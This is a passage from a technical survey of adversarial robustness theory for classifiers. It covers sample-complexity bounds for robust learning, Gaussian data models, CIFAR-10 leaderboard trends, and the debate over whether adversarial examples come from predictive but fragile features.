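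3. If a subset includes example i, its minimiser is right on all of U(xᵢ), and so at zᵢ. A subset whose minimiser is wrong at r particular points must therefore leave out all r of the corresponding examples. Only one subset in 2^r does.
4. The points zᵢ are now fixed, so the usual counting bound applies. If q exceeds d, the classifiers in H can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on these points. By step 3, each pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets.
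5. Together, these patterns must account for the one subset in sixteen from step 2, so

1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d × 2^(−q/5)

The exponential factor makes the right-hand side small when q is large. At q = 60d, the right-hand side is (60e/4096)^d, or about 0.04^d. This is below 1/16 for every d of at least 1, so the inequality fails, and it also fails for every larger q. At most 60d examples can therefore fail, whatever n and the perturbation sets are. The size of the perturbation sets doesn't matter because the proof uses only one alteration of each example.

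If we draw n + 1 examples from P and hold out a random one for testing, this count means that the test example fails with probability at most 60d/(n + 1). The expected adversarial risk of a vote trained on n examples is therefore also at most 60d/(n + 1). For d = 10, getting this bound down to 1% takes about 60,000 examples. The constant 60 is not the smallest possible, because the inequality in step 5 already fails at about 33d when d is large.

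Even when the expected risk is bounded, an unlucky sample can still give a bad vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore train a separate vote on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and take a majority among these votes. The average of their risks is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. If the final majority misclassifies an altered input, so do at least half of the separate votes, so the final risk is at most twice the average.

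### Why a vote succeeds where one minimiser fails

An attacker can fool a single classifier with any altered input that it gets wrong, but fooling a majority vote takes an altered input that at least half of the classifiers get wrong.

Montasser's proof uses this difference. Suppose someone fixes in advance one alteration φ(x) for each input x. Classifying φ(x) correctly is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d, and the minimisers make no training errors on it. Their average error rate is therefore of order d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor that a more careful argument removes. The map φ may depend on P and on the learning algorithm, but not on the sample that produced a minimiser. For example, φ(x) can be the alteration of x that fools the largest share of all possible minimisers. So for all but a fraction of order d/n of inputs, no single alteration fools half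 or more of the minimisers. An attacker who knows the minimiser can choose φ to suit it, and the error rate on the attacked inputs can then stay high however large n is.

For the class that defeats proper learners, take n different natural inputs from the set of 3n. A single minimiser trained on all but one of them can be vulnerable on the one left out, whichever one that is, so all n can fail. With the vote, at most eight can fail. For each failure, step 1 shows that at least a quarter of all subsets have a minimiser that is wrong at zᵢ, and only one classifier in the class is wrong there. At most four classifiers can each be the minimiser of at least a quarter of the subsets. By step 3, each of these classifiers can be wrong at no more than two of the points zᵢ, since only one subset in eight leaves out three given examples.

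Hanneke and Shaeiri also show when a proper learner can match the majority vote. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples, even under attack.

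The class above has no finite projection number. When all the classifiers built for one set vote, at most one dissents from the majority at any input. If the projection number were a finite k, then for a large enough set that one dissenter would be less than a fraction 1/k of the voters, so some classifier in the class would have to agree with the majority at every input. No classifier does, because those built for this set each disagree with the majority at their own weak points, and those built for other sets disagree with it on the natural inputs.

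### When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, a minimiser can make adversarial errors on its own training examples, so step 3 no longer holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace it with a comparison of averages. Suppose the best classifier in H makes r adversarial errors on the whole sample. A random subset contains about half of those errors, and its minimiser does at least as well on that subset, so minimisers average at most r/2 errors on examples they were trained on. Errors on omitted examples can be only slightly more frequent, because a coin toss decides whether each example is included, and a class of VC dimension d can match q coin tosses better than chance only by a margin of order √(dq).

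A simple majority vote could still have twice the best possible risk, because an example that half of the minimisers get wrong counts as a full error. The learner therefore uses about a third of the sample to choose what share of the votes an answer of 1 needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

R_adv(f) ≤ R* + C [ √( R* (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

where C is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. If R* is zero, the extra risk is of order d/n, as in the realisable setting. For larger R*, the square root dominates and leads to the d/ε² in the table.

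Montasser's agnostic learner instead uses the same approach as the 2019 paper. It finds the largest part of the sample on which some classifier in H has no adversarial errors, then applies boosting to bagged votes on that part. This introduces the additional log² factor.

### How many minimisers the vote needs

Computing all 2^n minimisers is infeasible for a realistic n, so Montasser's algorithm computes a random selection of them, on the order of d* + log(1/δ). The dual VC dimension d* appears because the selected classifiers, as in the 2019 learner, must approximate the full vote at every input at once. The 2026 results therefore remove d* from the number of examples needed, but not from the computation. The 2019 learner needed on the order of n^d runs of robust empirical risk minimisation, which is about 6 × 10^47 for 60,000 examples and d = 10. Bagging's runs are also independent, so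 many machines can share them, whereas boosting must proceed in sequence.

Montasser proves that a learner that knows the class only through the minimisers it receives cannot avoid the dependence on d*. For every d and every number of examples, any learner that makes fewer than 2^(d+1) − 1 runs has an adversarial risk above 20%, with probability at least 1/3, for some P and some class with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10, even 2,046 runs can fail. By contrast, in ordinary realisable learning, a majority vote of three minimisers trained on separate data achieves the optimal rate.

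The case d = 1, where d* is 3, shows why. Suppose the learner makes two runs and receives classifiers f₁ and f₂, neither of which is the robust one. The class is built so that for any two such classifiers, there are two inputs u and v with these properties:

- f₁ answers 0 on both.
- f₂ answers 1 on both.
- Every other classifier, including the robust one, answers 1 on one of them and 0 on the other.

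The learner's classifiers do not distinguish u from v, so it can't tell which of the two should get 1. The attacker can move a test example with label 1 to the input that should get 1, and a test example with label 0 to the other input. Whatever the learner answers on u and v, it is wrong in half of the equally likely cases. The full construction contains many shuffled copies of these inputs, so a test example almost always comes from a copy that the training data did not cover.

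This lower bound does not apply to a learner that can use other knowledge of H. For linear classifiers, d* is only d, so the number of runs is moderate in any case.

### Conditions on the guarantee

Both 2026 papers are preprints. Montasser discloses using ChatGPT and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs. The realisable bound has two independent proofs by different methods, and the leave-one-out argument is short enough to check by hand. The only proof of the optimal agnostic bound is in Hanneke and Shaeiri's paper.

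The learner must know the perturbation sets, because every minimiser has to classify every point in U(x) correctly for each training example x. The guarantee does not cover perturbations outside these sets. It is also only relative to the most robust classifier in H, which may not be very robust. In the earlier threshold example, where no classifier has an adversarial risk below 10%, a learner can meet its target with an adversarial risk of 10% plus ε.

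The theorems also assume that robust empirical risk minimisation always succeeds. For neural networks, even checking robustness at a single input can be computationally infeasible, and adversarial training only approximates the minimisation. Step 3 of the proof requires a classifier that withstands every permitted alteration of its training examples. If the attack used in training misses some alterations, the trained classifier can be wrong at zᵢ even though its subset included example i. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks would still reduce robust overfitting, but leave this to future work.

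Even with exact minimisation, high-dimensional classes need many examples. Linear classifiers on images with 784 pixels have VC dimension 785, so with 60,000 examples the limit 60d/(n + 1) is about 78%. A network that can fit any two-class labelling of 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the limit stays above 100% until n reaches 3 million, and a limit of 1% takes at least 300 million images. The ordinary VC bound has the same weakness. The match between the robust and ordinary rates therefore doesn't explain why Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points more accurate under attack on training images than on test images.

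The two rates match when each is measured on the hardest distribution for that kind of learning. On an easier distribution, both kinds may need far fewer examples, but robust learning may still need many more than ordinary learning, as in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model.

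## Data models in which robustness costs more examples or more computation

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn a classifier with high accuracy on natural inputs, but robustness takes many more. Unlike the theorems that hold for every distribution P, the model fixes the form of the distribution, so the learner has to find only one vector.

### The Gaussian model

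The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d features. Inputs with label +1 are normally distributed around a centre θ, and inputs with label −1 around −θ, with standard deviation σ in every feature. The unknown θ has length about √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so each feature alone gives almost no information about the label.

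The obvious learner averages y·x over its n examples to get a weight vector w, then predicts the sign of w·x. Each weight equals the matching feature of θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n. Suppose d is one million and σ is 19. After one example, the noise in each weight is 19 times as large as the signal, but on a new input the noise largely cancels in the sum over a million features. The margin y(w·x) averages about 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 360,000, so the classifier misclassifies only 0.3% of inputs.

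An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε can lower this margin by ε times the L1 norm of w. The noise in w doesn't cancel in this norm, because the norm adds the absolute values of the weights. After training on one example, the norm is about 15 million, so an attack with ε = 0.5 reduces a margin of about one million by 7.6 million, and nearly every input is vulnerable. Under the same attack, a learner that knew θ would lose at most about half of its margin and make almost no errors.

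The learner therefore has to average down the noise in the weights until εσ/√n is about 1 or less. This takes on the order of ε²σ² examples, or ε²√d, and in this case it takes about 90. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples, up to a constant factor, are enough when ε is at most 1/4. When ε is below a quarter of d^(−1/4), a single example gives a robust classifier.

### Why no learner can do much better

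The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including nonlinear ones with unlimited computing time. Schmidt and colleagues prove it by treating the features of θ as independent standard normal draws and working out what can be inferred about them from the training sample.

1. Let z be the average of y·x over the sample. Given the sample, θ is normally distributed around the vector m = z × n/(n + σ²).
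2. From the learner's point of view, a new input with label +1 is therefore normally distributed around m, and one with label −1 around −m, with the same spread.
3. If no feature of m exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract m from every input with label +1 and add it to every input with label −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
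4. Each feature of m has standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such features is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works as long as n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d).

Since σ² is of order √d, the lower bound is of order ε²√d/log d, which matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm. The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. With a million features, σ = 19 and ε = 0.5, the theorem shows that the average adversarial risk is at least 48% after three examples, but it leaves open whether any learner could succeed with fewer than 90.

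The attacker computes this one shift per class from the training sample alone, so the same shifts defeat every learner trained on that sample. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the familiar observation that an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another.

### Rounding removes the cost in a binary model

In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every feature is +1 or −1. Each feature of x agrees with the matching feature of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). With 10,000 features and τ = 0.08, each feature agrees 58% of the time, yet a classifier that uses one example as its weight vector misclassifies about 0.5% of new inputs.

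Linear classifiers are fragile here too. Even with the true θ as weights, the average margin is 2τd = 1,600, and changing every feature by 0.2 can reduce it by 2,000. At smaller ε a robust linear classifier exists, but learning it takes at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples. Mądry, Lala and colleagues (2018) give the intuition in *Lecture 13*. The learner has to get the sign of nearly every weight right, and each sign is like a coin with bias τ. Telling such a coin from a fair one takes about 1/τ² tosses, which is again of order √d.

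A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids the problem. It rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applies the linear rule learned from one example. Its adversarial risk is therefore as low as its standard risk.

The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, so the model predicts that rounding will help. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer that suppresses small changes to nearly black and nearly white pixels, and the network needed far fewer images to become robust. Even when trained without adversarial examples, it came close to the best published robustness at ε = 0.1. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values. This is good evidence that MNIST is an unusually easy test of L∞ robustness.

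### Why this doesn't contradict the distribution-free theorems

The bagging theorems match the number of examples needed for robust learning to the number needed for ordinary learning, taking the hardest distribution for each. For halfspaces (linear classifiers), the hardest distribution already requires order d examples without any attacker, so the theorems are consistent with the Gaussian model, where robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning.

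| Task, at a fixed accuracy | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, hardest distribution | order d | order d |
| Gaussian model | 1 | order ε²√d, up to a logarithm |
| Binary model, with rounding | 1 | 1 |

With a million features, ordinary learning in the Gaussian model takes one example and robust learning takes about 90. In the worst case, each takes on the order of a million. Hanneke and Shaeiri draw the same contrast between their result and the Gaussian one.

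Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) reach a similar conclusion by a simpler argument in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. If a list of N classifiers contains a robust one for every distribution the learner might face, robust empirical risk minimisation over the list needs only on the order of log N examples to reach a fixed accuracy. The Gaussian model has essentially 2^d possible centres, so on the order of d examples are enough. They extend the argument to data that resemble the output of a neural network generator, where the number of examples needed grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers in the generator. They take this as evidence that a shortage of data is not the general explanation for adversarial examples. But for a generator with a hundred million weights, the bound is far larger than most data sets.

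Real images may not behave like the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real data may be much less noisy, or that an algorithm may have built-in knowledge that singles out the right θ.

### CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack since 2018

Their experiments suggested that data were at least part of the problem. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached 47% accuracy on attacked test images, which was the best published result in 2018. They also trained networks on random subsets of several data sets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than adversarial accuracy did.

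The 47% figure is now out of date. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records a lower figure when someone finds a stronger attack. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The network in the 2018 row is of the same kind as Schmidt and colleagues'.

| Year | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
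|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 network at rank 1 on the leaderboard. Higher scores have appeared, but they depend on the attack. A modified version of the same network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to the modification. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists a defence with 79.1% under AutoAttack but only 48.8% under projected gradient descent.

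### What unlabelled and generated images add

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used the Gaussian model to explain the first big jump. One labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is about 99% accurate on natural inputs. The learner uses this classifier to guess labels for many unlabelled inputs, then averages those inputs as if the guesses were correct. The few wrong guesses have little effect, so the extra examples required for robustness can be unlabelled.

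Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason why unlabelled data can help. The adversarial risk is at most the standard risk plus the probability that a perturbation changes the prediction, and this probability doesn't depend on the labels. A learner can reduce it with unlabelled inputs and use its labelled ones to improve ordinary accuracy.

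The generated images in the later rows come from generators trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so they are not new draws from P. An information-theoretic limit like the one in the Gaussian model applies to any procedure that starts from the sample, including one that first trains a generator on it. The rise to 73.7% therefore shows that having only 50,000 images did not limit robustness to 47%. The earlier networks failed to use information that the images contained, and generators may help because their design builds in useful assumptions about what images look like.

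The networks also grew over these years, so extra images don't account for the whole rise. But three leaderboard entries use the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10. It reached 59.5% with unlabelled photographs, 63.4% with 100 million generated images, and 67.3% with 20 million images from a better generator, so better images helped more than a larger number of them.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the leading network, also estimated what more of the same would achieve. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

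loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The remaining letters are fitted constants, and B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The loss doesn't fall below E, however large N and D become. With perfect images, E corresponds to an accuracy under attack of about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same training method, and they call for a better algorithm because it would have a different curve.

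The ceiling of 90% can be explained by how people would perform on the same task. In one study, people looked at images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the leading network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from the participants' answers that people, too, would score only about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label. Suggala and colleagues had left open whether true labels stay constant within the usual radius, and the study suggests that for some images they don't. On those images, the corrupted-instance risk counts an error when a network gives the same label as people would. The study was small and concerned one network, so the figure of a tenth is rough.

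For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to push an attack's success rate below 10% in classifiers built from language models of different sizes. On a spam-detection task, when training used a strong attack that searches for harmful strings of text, the computation needed grew with model size to a power of between 0.55 and 0.66. A model ten times larger therefore needed roughly four times the computation. No model reached the target when training used a weaker attack that inserts random tokens.

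### Tasks that are easy to learn robustly only with unlimited computation

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may be computationally infeasible. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task where this happens.

The inputs of both classes look like standard Gaussian noise except along a hidden set of k directions. Along each of these, the values of one class cluster around certain points and those of the other class cluster around points in between. The clusters are placed so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments exactly match those of a normal distribution. The gap between neighbouring clusters is small in any one direction, but the gaps add up over the k directions, so anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify correctly even after sizeable perturbations.

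The list argument above shows that order d examples are enough to find the directions. A learner could try every candidate set and keep one that fits the examples, but the number of sets is exponential in a power of d, so the search is too slow to be practical.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that a large family of faster methods also fails. In the statistical query model, a learner can ask for the average of any function over the data and receives the answer with a small error, but it can't see individual examples. Most standard methods can work this way, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. On this task, any one average distinguishes the data from plain Gaussian noise for only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

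So far the task is hard even without an attacker. The last step adds one feature that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can now separate natural inputs perfectly using that feature alone, and an efficient algorithm can learn this classifier. An attacker who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase the feature, so a robust learner must again search for the hidden directions. Robust learning is still possible from few examples, but no efficient statistical query algorithm achieves it.

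This result challenges the bagging theorems, which assume that robust empirical risk minimisation can be carried out. It is weaker as an explanation of adversarial examples in photographs, because Bubeck and colleagues designed the distribution to be hard. They regard a similar result for natural distributions as the most important open question. People also recognise slightly altered photographs without apparent difficulty, so some feasible computation exists for that task. The statistical query model also excludes some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification, and Bubeck and colleagues only conjecture that such methods fail on their task.

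### How many parameters smooth fitting needs

A robust classifier also has to change slowly near the data, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that this can require a very large model. Scale the inputs to a length of about 1, and let L be the function's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance. Suppose that the labels contain some noise and that a model with p parameters fits n training examples better than the noise level by a margin γ. For data that satisfy an isoperimetric condition like the Gaussian one, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

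L ≥ γ √(nd/p)

The reason is concentration of measure. In d dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most inputs, typically varying by only L/√d. If one such function is fixed in advance, the probability that it fits the noise in n labels is at most about exp(−ndγ²/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent effectively about exp(p) different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about ndγ²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

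About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but the law then forces L to be at least order √d. To keep L at order 1, the model needs about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 150 million. This may partly explain why adversarial training benefits from networks far larger than ordinary accuracy requires. Real images vary mainly in a limited number of directions, as the MNIST measurements of concentration showed, so the effective d is probably smaller and fewer parameters are probably needed.

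The law gives a necessary condition, so a model with nd parameters may still be far from smooth. A smooth fit to the training data also need not generalise. The law doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise, which is more likely when the training set is very large. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may be another way to supply the extra capacity, since it combines many classifiers instead of enlarging one, but they don't prove that the two are equivalent.

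### Whether robustness costs accuracy

In the Gaussian model, the weights θ give both the best standard accuracy and the best robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a distribution where no classifier can have both, even with unlimited data.

In an example data model, one strong feature equals the label y (1 or −1) with probability 95% and −y otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features gives 99.9% accuracy. Using only the strong feature gives 95% accuracy, but a small perturbation can't change the prediction.

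Suppose the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct then looks exactly like a natural input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of natural inputs. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it follows the weak features on at least four fifths of them. Under attack, 95% of inputs show the same conflict between strong and weak features, but following the weak features now gives the wrong label. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

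The argument applies only if the classes overlap. After the attack, the other label is more probable given the input, so these errors would not count under Suggala and colleagues' definition with an optimal reference classifier. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual radius of 0.031. If classes lie more than two radii apart, a classifier that compares an input's distances to the two classes is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They conclude that the trade-off seen in practice comes from the training methods.

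Yang and colleagues' measurement rules out overlap between the balls around natural images as the reason for the loss of accuracy on these data sets. It shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images in the sample, but gives little evidence about whether a learner could find one that works on new images. Both the Gaussian model and the hidden-directions task have such classifiers, and learners still fail to find them when they lack enough examples or computation. Separation also doesn't determine what the labels inside the balls should be. If people no longer see a horse in an altered image of one, a classifier can be robust in Yang and colleagues' sense only by disagreeing with those people.

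In practice, defended networks still have lower standard accuracy than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the standard accuracy of defended networks from RobustBench with published figures for ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same architecture.

| Data set and attack | Defended networks | Average loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
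| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ up to 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

These averages mix networks from several years and training recipes, so they measure how much accuracy robust networks have lost so far, not how much they must lose. The smallest loss among the 41 CIFAR-10 networks was 2.2 points, and one ImageNet network was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

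Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in the Gaussian and binary models, additional examples can for a while widen the gap in standard error between robustly and ordinarily trained classifiers. They also identify whether and when further data begin to narrow it. On CIFAR-10, the leading defended network has come within about six percentage points of the 99.5% accuracy of the best ordinary networks, after training on 6,000 times as many images as the original data set contains.

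## Predictive but fragile features

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on natural images than ordinary ones. One explanation is that adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that standard image data sets contain many such patterns, and that networks are vulnerable because they learn them. On this view, a network that learns these patterns is succeeding at the i.i.d. learning task, because the patterns hold on fresh draws from P and using them therefore lowers the standard risk.

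### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P. With labels of +1 and −1, the usefulness of a feature is its correlation with the label:

E[y f(x)]

Its robust usefulness is the correlation that remains when an attacker picks the worst permitted alteration of each input:

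E[ min over x′ in U(x) of y f(x′) ]

A robust feature has positive usefulness and positive robust usefulness. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but robust usefulness below zero, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 if the attacker can change every feature by 0.06. The scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attack reduces it to −0.95. A learner that considers only correlation with the label will prefer this fragile average.

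Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two Gaussian classes, where fragility comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the natural spread of the data. Suppose one feature has class centres at +2 and −2 with standard deviation 1, and a second, independent feature has centres at +0.2 and −0.2 with standard deviation 0.05. The second feature separates the classes better, because its centres lie four standard deviations from the midpoint instead of two. The most accurate classifier gives it 40 times as much weight as the first and misclassifies about four inputs in a million. But an attacker who can move inputs by an L2 distance of 0.3 reduces the classifier's accuracy to 19%, because 0.3 is six standard deviations of the second feature.

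They prove that robust training still learns the correct centres but treats narrow features as more variable than they are. For one attack strength in their formula, the second feature's assumed standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.34, which gives the two features about equal weight. Accuracy falls slightly to 98.6% on natural inputs but rises to 96% under the same attack.

### Training on mislabelled images

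The main evidence that real images contain such features is an experiment in six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that might, for example, turn all cats into deer.
3. Change the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
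6. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the fixed-rule training set looks like a collection of ordinary photographs with every label wrong. Ilyas and colleagues report these accuracies on the ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
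| Changed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that learned the fixed rule from visible shapes would do worse, since it would label real cats as deer. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the small changes, which contain patterns that also correlate with the target class in natural images. If the first classifier had relied only on chance patterns in its own training sample, those patterns would not have helped on test images. Geometric explanations imply that errors lie close to most inputs, but not that another network could learn anything useful from the changes that lead to those errors.

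In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they altered a randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network's last-layer activations nearly matched those for the training image, then gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that the robust network ignores mostly stayed as they were in the random image, so they no longer predicted the label. Ordinary training on this "robust" data set produced a network with good accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to guide the alterations instead, the trained network had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

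### Transfer between models

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on samples from the same P learn similar fragile features. To test this, they used ResNet-50, a neural network, to build a fixed-rule training set and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that scored highest on ordinary test images after this training were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

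The result supports the idea that shared features cause transfer, but it is a correlation across five architectures. Some of them may resemble ResNet-50 more closely in other ways, which could raise both numbers. The experiment also doesn't show that all adversarial examples use predictive features, or what share do.

### Leaks and copies

When the target classes are random, visible features can leak into the small changes. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but every attack then pushes it by 0.1 towards the assigned label, and a network can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to such leaks. Leakage can't explain the 43.7%, because under the fixed rule a cat labelled as a dog still has a value of at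 least 0.9, and a network that learned from this feature would label real cats as dogs.

Eric Wallace objected that the second network only copies the first, whose predictions supplied the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be reproducing the first one's weights. The second network may well be copying features, but these would help on natural images only if they predict the label there, which is what Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues claim.

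### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. His attack pushes an image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting points, on the correct class. A change to a feature that all the networks share would affect the ten others too, so the attack has to rely on peculiarities of its target. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel:

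| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network gives the label that the fixed rule assigns | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows are for ordinary test images. The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call cats deer, as a person learning from them would. The same small ball around an image can therefore contain some adversarial examples with useful features and others without any.

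Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that as long as some do, a network will remain vulnerable even after every other flaw is removed. They add that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, as their explanation of transfer predicts. This is a good defence of the limited claim that useful fragile features exist and cause some of the vulnerability.

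They also argue, less convincingly, that networks trained on the fixed-rule set follow the fragile features more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's results with an ordinary L2 attack agree, with 33.2% correct labels and 27.3% fixed-rule labels. In the table, however, the ordinary attack gives the opposite order, so the preference for fragile features depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also describes a task whose data contain no fragile features in any reasonable sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could separate black from white even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when he trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped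 training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change sharply over short distances, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

He also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The threshold and parity classifiers, which agree on every even number, are such a pair. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related construction that adds a fragile feature that predicts nothing to a useful robust one. The sum still satisfies the definition.

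Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows Goh's construction, but point out that the construction couldn't produce their results, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to attach the wrong labels to the robust part. The evidence for predictive fragile features therefore comes from the experiment, and the definition alone doesn't capture its result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two causes and calls examples "adversarial bugs" when they exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights instead of features of the data.

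### Whether the features help in other learning tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter test of usefulness in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reason that a useful feature should help several kinds of learning, as natural images do. They used Ilyas and colleagues' method to build robust and non-robust versions of two data sets, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that don't use labels. They measured how well a linear classifier could predict the classes from what each network had learned.

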